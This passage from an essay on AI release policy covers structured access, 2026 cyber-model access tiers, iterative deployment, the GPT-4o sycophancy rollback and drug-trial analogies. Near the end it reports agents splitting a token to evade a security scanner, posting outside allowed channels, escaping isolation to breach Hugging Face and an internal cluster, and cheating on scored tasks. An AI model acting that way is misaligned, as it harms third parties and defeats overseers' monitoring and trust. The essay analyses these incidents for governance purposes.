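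### Six degrees of openness

An interface is one of several arrangements between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* distinguishes six:

| Option | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing they can use, though perhaps an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Staged | Successive versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat window for requests | Midjourney |
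| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The more open the options in this range are, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit a system and the less its developer can prevent misuse. Staged release doesn't fit neatly in the range because it is a schedule, while the other five are kinds of access. The developer can also limit any of the middle options to approved people. This works poorly for downloads, because an approved researcher can send the file to an unapproved colleague. It works better for hosted models, although users can share passwords or screens. Outsiders can also learn some of what the developer withholds about a hosted model. For example, they worked out the sizes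 of the GPT-3 models by testing them through the API.

Between 2018 and 2022, large companies moved towards more closed releases, especially for their most powerful language models. Models with fewer than six billion parameters generally stayed fairly open.

### What a provider cannot see

In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, wanted to find out whether GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had no access to the model, so he persuaded a doctoral student with access to run his requests. For two weeks he published about one self-help post a day. For each post he wrote the title, a summary and the opening sentences, then chose among five to ten continuations from GPT-3 and edited very little. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. OpenAI did not notice, and Porr ended the posts himself.

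Monitoring could catch the AI Dungeon stories because the text itself was harmful. Porr instead deceived readers by publishing unobjectionable generated text under a human name, on a site that OpenAI was not monitoring. Another person interviewed about GPT-3 thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher on fake news and use the same account to mass-produce it.

Context was also hard to write into the rules. An OpenAI employee explained that the company was happy for a researcher to quote GPT-3 in a paper or show it to friends, but not for someone to ask it about Muhammad on stage in London. The employee found it very hard to draft legal terms that allowed the first two uses but not the third.

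This problem is acute in computer security. Companies pay specialists, called penetration testers, to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester and a criminal may send a model exactly the same request, and the provider cannot tell from the request whether the system's owner agreed to the break-in. But the provider can find out something about the user before the work begins, and in 2026 the leading developers built their release policies around doing so.

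### Who gets the strongest cyber models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It had found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

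*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how Anthropic chose the roughly 150 organisations it added in June. A successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Choosing members by the harm an attack could cause favours organisations with the most to protect. These are not necessarily the least likely to leak or misuse the model, so the security requirements have to cover that risk separately.

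Anthropic conceded in the announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such abilities, and that it knew of no developer that had built safeguards good enough for general release. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model. This borrows from staged release but makes better use of the weaker model, because the developer learns whether a filter works and whether it annoys honest users. Those findings probably carry over to a stronger model more reliably than a record of what criminals did with the weaker one.

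In October Anthropic merged this project with an older scheme for vetted security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and flight software |
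| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Time to decide | Two days | Two weeks, longer when demand is high | No target; Anthropic reviews with the US government |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation that wants Red Team Access has to run background checks on its users and supply proof of its work, such as professional certificates or a past test report with the client's details removed. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do with the models to check for misuse. It bars some acts in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

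Several of these rules address problems OpenAI faced in 2020. A limit on named users and a ban on personal devices make it harder to borrow a friend's access, as Porr did. Members need separate approval to serve their own customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let those customers send the model their own requests. OpenAI similarly once refused to approve open-ended applications.

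By early December the programme included a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had also announced that from 15 December members of the lowest tier would need phishing-resistant log-ins and could no longer use long-lived API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect to the model. Stolen credentials would let an attacker bypass the vetting.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its model Astra. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools, the model could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without a person directing every stage. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but reserve its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Ordinary customers and testers would therefore use the same model under different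 limits, a separation of uses that the GPT-3 interface first made possible.

The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI would not name them. Members of Daybreak Blue, its tier for defensive work, were next in line. A stricter tier, Daybreak Red, covers penetration testing and exploit writing. In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model also rated Critical, and said that all approved Red customers would get it within weeks (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

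### The evidence for widening access

Before opening its tiers, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber challenges and ran each one five times under each tier's safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the results. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

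Anthropic said these results gave it confidence to widen access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The results are good evidence that the lower tier still restrains the model. In Red Team Access, however, the model's success rate is 68 per cent, about the same as the 67.6 per cent it achieves with no safeguards, which suggests that the filters offer no protection on operations like these. Anthropic still blocks some acts in real time, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise, safety in this tier depends on how well Anthropic chooses users and whether it notices those it should not have admitted, neither of which a benchmark can measure.

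Anthropic also cited members' results. Between April and July, Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems. This is strong evidence of benefit, although the figure comes from a survey of only some partners and does not measure how many flaws were fixed. Anthropic says that checking and patching are now the slow steps. The figure is not evidence about misuse. The first members were large, known organisations with a great deal to lose, so their good conduct is weak evidence of how the thousands of smaller applicants who followed would behave.

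OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. About one attempt in 12 therefore got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts to catch those. Before widening access to the advanced functions, OpenAI wanted to watch the testers and become confident that Astra had "the right calibration", according to Fortune. An outsider could not tell from that phrase what result would delay wider access.

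### Dependence on the provider's judgement

A company that decides who may use the best defensive tools has considerable power over everyone who needs them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A bank with access may repair its software months before a competitor without it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

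Developers have reasons both to widen access and to restrict it. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it earns more if it decides that wider access is safe. But it would also suffer most of the embarrassment if an approved customer did something terrible, which gives it a reason to refuse small or unfamiliar applicants, even honest ones. Safeguards can also hinder honest users outside the programmes. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

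National interest also affects who gets access. Anthropic reviews the top tier with the US government, so a foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid at that level depends on both. OpenAI has given NATO's communications agency and the French, German and Polish cyber authorities access to its cyber models, as *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes. Countries outside the alliance have less reason to expect access.

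Structured access does not require any of this. Shevlane points out that a developer could hand decisions about access to someone else, or that governments could regulate them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. In 2026, though, both companies wrote the rules, judged the applications and assessed the results themselves.

### How long the control lasts

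Like staged release, interface control depends on the developer being ahead of others. It works better than staged release while that lead lasts, but it stops working once anyone can download a comparable model. For GPT-3, this took fairly long. Meta released OPT-175B, a downloadable model of the same size, about two years after GPT-3's interface opened.

Developers now expect much less time. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that within six to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic was urging organisations to hurry, so it had some reason to give a short estimate. The control ends when somebody releases a comparable model without restricting its dangerous functions. OpenAI announced Astra's critical rating only three months after the prediction, but it restricted those functions too.

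If the prediction is right, that could happen between December 2026 and June 2027. The partners admitted in April 2026 would then have had roughly eight to 14 months to find and repair their flaws. An independent researcher who could first apply for Mythos-level access in October would have had two to eight months. Slow vetting therefore shortens the head start it is meant to protect, especially for small organisations, which are admitted last.

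A comparable open model also makes withdrawing access less effective. A customer whom OpenAI banned in 2020 could not get a model like GPT-3 elsewhere. Once there is a good substitute, a ban only slightly inconveniences a criminal, while honest users who obey the provider's rules may end up with the weaker tool. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

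The developer can renew its control with each new model, since the newest one is by definition ahead, but it cannot keep any particular ability restricted for long. A year of restriction may be enough if an ability is dangerous only while defenders are unprepared, but it merely postpones the problem if the ability stays dangerous however long people prepare, as help with a biological weapon might.

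### The case for open weights

Besides claiming that control is futile, people who favour publishing weights can point to the benefits for research. With the weights, a researcher can examine a model's internals, retrain it to see what changes, and run exactly the same version again in five years. A hosted model allows only the experiments its owner supports, and the owner can alter or retire it between studies. Shevlane proposes that providers let academics run tests on a model's internals remotely. That would help, but the company being studied would still choose which tests they could run.

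Openness also limits the concentration of power. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* observes that a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, decide how systems used worldwide behave. Those who have the weights can adapt a model to a language or purpose that its maker never cared about, and no company can cut off their access to it. More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a multilingual model, in the open, with over 30 groups settling questions from the choice of data to the carbon footprint. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A security team can do the same with secret code, whereas Anthropic's programme normally requires members to let the company retain their data.

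The strongest argument is that a model's danger should be measured by how much its release adds to what criminals can already do with search engines, hired help and the models they have already downloaded. A model is not dangerous merely because it can explain how to write a phishing email. By this test, restricting a model that is no better than existing open ones protects nobody and takes a useful tool away from people who would have used it well. The test also fairly requires those who want restrictions to show what a wrongdoer could do with the new model that they could not do without it.

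The test gives a different answer for a model that is far ahead. If Mythos Preview could do what Anthropic claimed in April 2026, publishing its weights would have added a large risk, because attackers had nothing like it. The test can also miss risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent over the one before. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little, yet after the tenth release there would be about 63 per cent more attacks than at the start.

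The usual reply to the case for openness is that a laboratory can offer a model through an interface first and publish the weights later, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published. This is a good reason to start with an interface when the possible harm is severe and the evidence is thin.

Irreversibility is a weaker reason for keeping a model behind an interface than for starting there. Waiting also does harm, some of it hard to undo. A company that spends several years as the only source of an essential tool may become very difficult to displace, and defenders who were refused access cannot get back the months in which attackers were ahead of them. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports restricting a dangerous ability while it is new. Once comparable models are free to download, the argument has little force, and the benefits of independent study and local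 use count for more. The access programmes of 2026 make no provision for that change. They admit more people to a hosted model, but the company keeps the weights.

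## Is product development a good model?

The access programmes of 2026 begin with a few customers and admit more as the developer gains confidence. AI companies took this method from software companies, which have long used it to release ordinary products. Whether it suits a dangerous model depends on what the developer can learn from its first users and whether it learns this in time.

### How software companies release products

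Suppose an online shop wants a new payment page. Its programmers expect to be wrong about some of what customers want, so they first build the simplest version that customers can use (a minimum viable product). They show this page to a random 1 per cent of customers and compare that group's purchases and complaints with everyone else's (an A/B test). If the page does well, they extend it to 10 per cent of customers and then to all of them. If payments start to fail, they return everyone to the old page (a rollback).

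The method works here because mistakes do little harm. A failed payment appears in the shop's records within minutes and loses the shop at most one sale, and the customer can try again. The first customers were a random sample, so they probably resemble the rest.

OpenAI updates ChatGPT in a similar way. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for GPT-4o, which had five major updates in its first year. Staff test each new version's abilities and safety, experts talk to it, and a small number of users then try it in an A/B test.

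Traditionally, use begins after research ends. If a company needs people to use its product before it can finish the research, it can never leave the consequences to somebody downstream.

### Iterative deployment as a safety policy

OpenAI's leaders came to present this habit as a way of making AI safe. In July 2021 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a conference panel that safe AI systems require "iterative deployment". He did not think developers could build a very powerful system in isolation, make sure it was safe and only then launch it, as some people wanted. He added that the developer must keep the system under control and be able to withdraw it. OpenAI could do this with GPT-3 because customers had no copy of it.

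OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gave another reason, that society needs time to adjust to increasingly capable AI. The company's fullest statement, *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive suddenly but now regards the first such system as one point in a series of increasingly useful ones. OpenAI reasons that if progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

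The statement allows for exceptions. If a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release the AI's inventions while keeping the AI itself private. By 2026 the company was already limiting its strongest cyber functions to trusted users. It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

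OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies the policy to the company's own staff. They were using a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it behaved in ways OpenAI's tests had missed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is good evidence for letting a small group use a model under close monitoring, but weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, because OpenAI found these failures while only its staff had access.

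### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 statement gave the company's initial decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of the old way of thinking. According to OpenAI, a laboratory that expects a sudden leap can only practise for it, and so treats existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, praised most of the statement but thought it misrepresented GPT-2 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He considered the 2019 release to be iterative deployment already, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap.

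Brundage seems to have the better case on the history. OpenAI's stated concern in 2019 was misuse of GPT-2 itself, and it gathered evidence about that misuse between releases. The company's version is partly true, because at least one senior employee regarded the decision as partly symbolic, a rehearsal for more dangerous models. But people who expect gradual progress also expect dangerous models, so they have just as much reason to rehearse.

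His other objection matters more for future releases. Brundage thought the statement placed the burden of proof on anyone who was worried. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". OpenAI does not address the circularity in this position. If companies learn about danger mainly by releasing models, nobody will have much evidence of danger before a release, so a rule that requires such evidence will nearly always favour release.

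The policy also depends heavily on the claim that progress is continuous. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, rejected several of the statement's key assumptions but thought it was a strong document for anyone who accepts them. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with small changes each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Even if average progress is smooth, a particular ability can go from useless to useful in a single version.

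### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively agreeable. It praised almost any idea, and users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

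OpenAI watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday staff knew something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the old model back five days after the update first went out.

The rollback worked, but OpenAI had approved the launch on the basis of misleading measurements. OpenAI reports that its standard tests generally looked good and that people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

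A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and it believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Both the training and the A/B test therefore relied partly on users' approval.

OpenAI argued afterwards that real use helps it to spot problems its tests miss. It had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The argument is fair for personal advice, but some testers had sensed this fault before the launch, so the case does not show that only the public could have found it. OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good, and to add an opt-in trial phase for users.

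The software developer Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good post-mortem after an outage. Publishing such accounts is a software industry habit that AI companies would do well to keep. But restoring the old model could only correct future conversations. It could not help anyone who had stopped taking a medicine that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged it.

### Five conditions for learning by release

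A company can learn safely from a release if the harm is visible, appears soon, is small at first and can be reversed, and if early users resemble later ones. The flattery from OpenAI's model met most of these conditions. Users noticed it within days, OpenAI could restore the old model, and the people in the A/B test were ordinary users. Other harms meet far fewer of the conditions.

Harm is hard to detect even when a company hosts the model and can read what it writes. The victim of a fraudulent letter may never learn that an AI wrote it, and the company sees a polite letter without knowing that its claims are false. Harm can also be spread over many steps that each look acceptable. In one run, the long-running model that OpenAI tested on its staff split an access token, a kind of password, in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that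 examines the whole sequence of actions.

Some harms also take longer to appear than the interval between releases. A school may need years to find out whether students who write with AI learn less, and a company cannot speed this up by recruiting more students to a study. OpenAI allowed two days for early monitoring of the GPT-4o update, which was long enough to notice a fault that people could see in a single conversation but would not have been long enough to detect emotional dependence that grew slowly.

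A limited rollout keeps harm small by giving fewer people access. This works when each user can suffer or cause only a little harm, as with the payment page. It works much less well against the dangers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which counts harm as severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A single user might be able to cause that much harm. Restricting a model to 1 per cent of users makes it less likely that such a user has access, but the harm could be just as great if one does.

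Switching off a model is also not enough to reverse a release. The long-running model once posted a result on a public website, although its instructions allowed posting only to an internal channel. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it. The method was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the method had been a way to attack a hospital's computers.

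Early users chosen at random represent a company's current customers, but not criminals who are waiting for the full release or customers who will later find new uses. OpenAI saw much less use of ChatGPT for personal advice a year before the flattery incident, so a sample of the same people taken then would have been a poor guide to later use.

Product development is therefore a reasonable model for finding errors, rude responses and unpopular features in a hosted system. It is a poor model for rare, severe misuse, because the first visible case may be the disaster the company wanted to prevent. Many harms fall between these extremes, and for them it helps to work out how strongly a record without incidents suggests that the system is safe.

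### Illustration: 10,000 uses without harm

Suppose a company watches 10,000 uses of a new model and sees no harm. If each use independently has probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the company cannot rule out a rate that high at 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to use the same approximation. When none of *n* patients has had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*.

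If 3 in 10,000 uses caused harm, 100 million uses would cause 30,000 cases. A hundred million uses is not many for a product with 500 million weekly users.

The calculation assumes that the company notices every case. If its monitoring catches only one case in ten, the limit is ten times higher, at 30 in 10,000 uses, or 300,000 cases in 100 million.

These are upper limits, not forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire, and recommends combining the record with other knowledge. A company whose laboratory tests suggest that harm is very rare may reasonably expect far fewer than 30,000 cases. But if criminals are avoiding the trial, even the upper limit is too low.

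### Illustration: release now or wait for a test

How much the company should pay for better evidence depends on the alternatives. Suppose a system can be used for two periods and has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. Society gains 10 in each period if the system is safe and loses 60 in each if it is harmful.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it irreversibly | −4 | −4 | −8 |
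| Release it, and withdraw it after one period if it is harmful | −4 | +8 | +4 |
| Wait one period for a perfect test | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Wait one period for a test that catches a share *s* of harmful systems | 0 | 8 − 12(1 − *s*) | 8 − 12(1 − *s*) |

Each period of use without further information is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4. Once the company can recognise harmful systems and keep them out of use, only the gain from safe ones remains, which is 0.8 × 10, or 8. An imperfect test lets through a share 1 − *s* of harmful systems, which reduces that value by 12(1 − *s*).

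Waiting for the imperfect test is better than reversible release only if *s*, the share of harmful systems the test catches, exceeds 2/3. If the test catches half of them, waiting is worth +2, so the company would do better to release the system and watch it. This supports Altman's doubts about perfecting a system in isolation, if the laboratory's tests are poor.

But the +4 for reversible release assumes that one period of use always reveals the harm. If use reveals a harmful system only with probability *r*, the value falls to 4 − 12(1 − *r*), and unless *r* also exceeds 2/3, society would be better off if nobody ever released the system. When both methods are imperfect, release beats waiting only if *r* exceeds *s* by more than one-third (for example, 0.9 against 0.5). The test has this advantage because running it exposes nobody to a period of possible harm.

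A limited rollout could reduce that exposure. If a trial on 5 per cent of users always revealed the harm, the first-period loss would be only 0.2 and the total would be 7.8, nearly as much as with the perfect test. If such a trial found only 5 per cent of harmful systems, it would be almost worthless. The value of starting small therefore depends on how quickly evidence accumulates as use grows, which differs from one harm to another. A trial on 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users could easily reveal rude replies, but it might reveal nothing about what happens to a labour market when everyone has the system.

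### What economists conclude about waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this choice for irreversible land development. If the owner will learn more about the consequences before deciding, waiting has an additional value, because the owner can still decide either way. They called this quasi-option value. In the illustration above, the perfect test gives waiting a quasi-option value of 8, because a company that expected to learn nothing would never release the system and would gain nothing from waiting.

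Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives without development from information that only development can produce. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the California coast, which strengthens the case for some drilling. A biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest case was more common in environmental decisions. They also stressed that even when learning requires development, it matters how much development is needed.

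Experts can test some effects of an AI model in a closed setting, but not others. They can test whether it helps them break into a computer, for example, but they can't find out how teenagers will behave after two years of talking to it.

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different advice, largely because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn about the risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn whether a disaster is coming as time passes, however widely they have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. For example, if that probability starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year, two years without one reduce it to about 8 per cent. In this model, society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting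 in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

They also find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. Faster growth also makes the distant benefits so large that a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, with a probability equal to the share of possible adoption that has taken place. If adoption is reversible, the best policy is either full adoption at once or none, because a half-sized trial misses half of the harmful systems. With the figures in the illustration, full release under this rule is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent.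 If adoption is irreversible, a planner who is optimistic about AI should slow down, while a moderately pessimistic one may still want some adoption to learn from.

Neither assumption fits every harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, people learn both by expanding a technology and by waiting, and some side effects become visible only after the technology has been at a large enough scale for long enough. They recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology, given what it knows, and forbids companies from going further. As evidence comes in, the limit rises or stays the same.

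A company in this model knows at least as much as the regulator and cares relatively less about harm. If it still chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has a reason that would also persuade the regulator, such as the chance of bad news soon. The regulator can therefore let it go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows privately and however it weighs gains against harm. They assume that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, which is a strong assumption for models that people can download.

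These models are theoretical, and nobody has measured how quickly use or time reveals the harms of AI. But they show that a defender of iterative deployment has to claim both that use reveals the relevant harm much better than a test would and that the company can still reverse the harm once it appears. OpenAI could reasonably claim both for some faults in ChatGPT's tone, but neither claim is very plausible for an AI model that helps people make weapons.

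### The company's own calculation

A company that makes the decision itself will also weigh the outcomes differently from society. Suppose that in the illustration it receives all of the gain but bears only a tenth of the harm, so that it loses 6 a period from a harmful system instead of 60. Each period of use is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6, or +6.8, to the company. Irreversible release brings it 13.6 over the two periods, although society loses 8. Waiting for a perfect test brings the company only 8, so it will prefer to release now and will readily accept the argument for learning from users.

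Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that, in general, firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for the social media companies that carry it. Taxing each use according to the expected damage in its sector would correct this. If a government cannot set different taxes for different sectors, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk is low enough.

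### What drug trials add

Medicine also has a method for learning gradually from people. A drug company usually gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers first, mainly to find a safe dose. It then tries the drug on hundreds of patients, and often thousands, and compares them with people who receive another treatment or a placebo. This resembles a limited rollout, but it has several protections that product development lacks.

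Volunteers in a drug trial must give informed consent and can leave at any time. An ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug. The company must state in advance which outcome it will measure. In many large trials, a separate committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial, under rules the organisers wrote before they had any results.

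OpenAI's procedure for GPT-4o had few of these features. The company chose the measures, ran the trial, interpreted the results and stood to gain from the launch. It later promised an opt-in testing phase, which suggests that users in the earlier A/B tests had not specifically agreed to take part. If OpenAI had written a rule beforehand that unease among several experts was enough to delay a launch, it might have delayed this one despite the favourable figures. A rule that covered only particular harms would have helped less, because flattery was not among the harms listed.

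Drug trials also miss some side effects. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, its risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Doctors therefore keep reporting side effects after a drug reaches the market. Approved drugs still go through a kind of iterative deployment, but they start from much better evidence.

The comparison has limits. A drug stays the same throughout its trials, whereas a company may replace a language model several times a year, so a trial lasting years would produce results about a model that nobody uses any more. Gans notes that advance screening, which is normal for drugs and building codes, works when what is tested behaves in the world as it did in the laboratory. This is harder to rely on when the effects depend on how people react. AI companies could run shorter trials and repeat them after large changes. Somebody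 would still have to decide which changes are large, and OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

AI companies could quite easily adopt independent approval and fixed stopping rules from the medical model, because neither depends on a product staying the same, but consent is harder to transfer.

### People who never chose to take part

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could do this. He exaggerates about other industries, since online shops and social networks experiment on their customers all the time. But his claim is true of medicine, and his objection is stronger when the people affected are not customers.

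A patient who joins a drug trial accepts a risk mostly to her own body. Someone who uses an AI system to write fraudulent letters puts other people at risk, and the user cannot consent for those people, who have accepted no terms of service and may never have heard of the company. OpenAI has written that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops, and that iterative deployment has helped bring more people into the discussion. But a say is much weaker than a right to refuse, and people who join the discussion after a release can influence only later releases.

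Defenders of early release reply that laboratory tests miss what people actually do. Gans gives the example of schools, where generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but may over a longer period give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory study might find the first effect, miss the second, and lead a regulator to delay something useful. Delay also affects people who had no say in it, including students the tool would have helped.

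This reply shows that some real use is necessary, but not that the company has to release the tool to everyone at first. Schools could volunteer, with the agreement of parents and students, and researchers could compare them with similar schools that wait. The trial might take a year or more, and the company would lose some sales in the meantime. But the company would probably learn more than it would from a general release, which would leave no schools without the tool for comparison.

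A company cannot ask everyone who might receive a fraudulent letter for permission to release a model, and if each of them could refuse, no company could release anything. For risks to outsiders, approval by a public body is the nearest substitute for consent. Companies often have less need to experiment on outsiders than it seems. A company can pay experts to test in a closed setting whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and it has little to gain from waiting for a real victim. Effects on learning or friendship can be studied only through real use, but they fall first on users, whom the company can ask for consent. Disinformation is a harder case because it harms people who never used the model and its effects depend on how the whole public responds.

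## When harm can come before release

Testing a model in a closed setting protects outsiders only if the setting stays closed. Review before publication, staged release and access through an interface all depend on this, because they control research as it leaves the laboratory, on the assumption that nothing harmful happens earlier.

Biologists have long known that research can cause harm before it is released. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died after catching smallpox in the building where a research group was working on the virus. Better review of the group's papers could not have prevented her death.

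Theft also gets around controls on release. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the American plutonium bomb, gave its design to the Soviet Union in 1945, when the United States had published nothing about it. Someone who steals a model's weights gets what an open release would have provided, and the developer may not know they were stolen. Withholding weights is therefore effective only to the extent that the laboratory can keep them secure.

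A laboratory can also cause harm by using its own model. This hardly mattered when OpenAI's staff explored GPT-3 before announcing it, because the model only produced text for them to read. Many models in 2026 act as *agents*, which run programs, operate other software and work on a task for hours with little supervision. An agent can damage someone else's computer while its developer is still deciding whether to release it.

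### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards the models would need in deployment. During the tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of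 OpenAI's research clusters.

Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, so they kept working for days. The program didn't check this, and the extra work didn't raise their scores.

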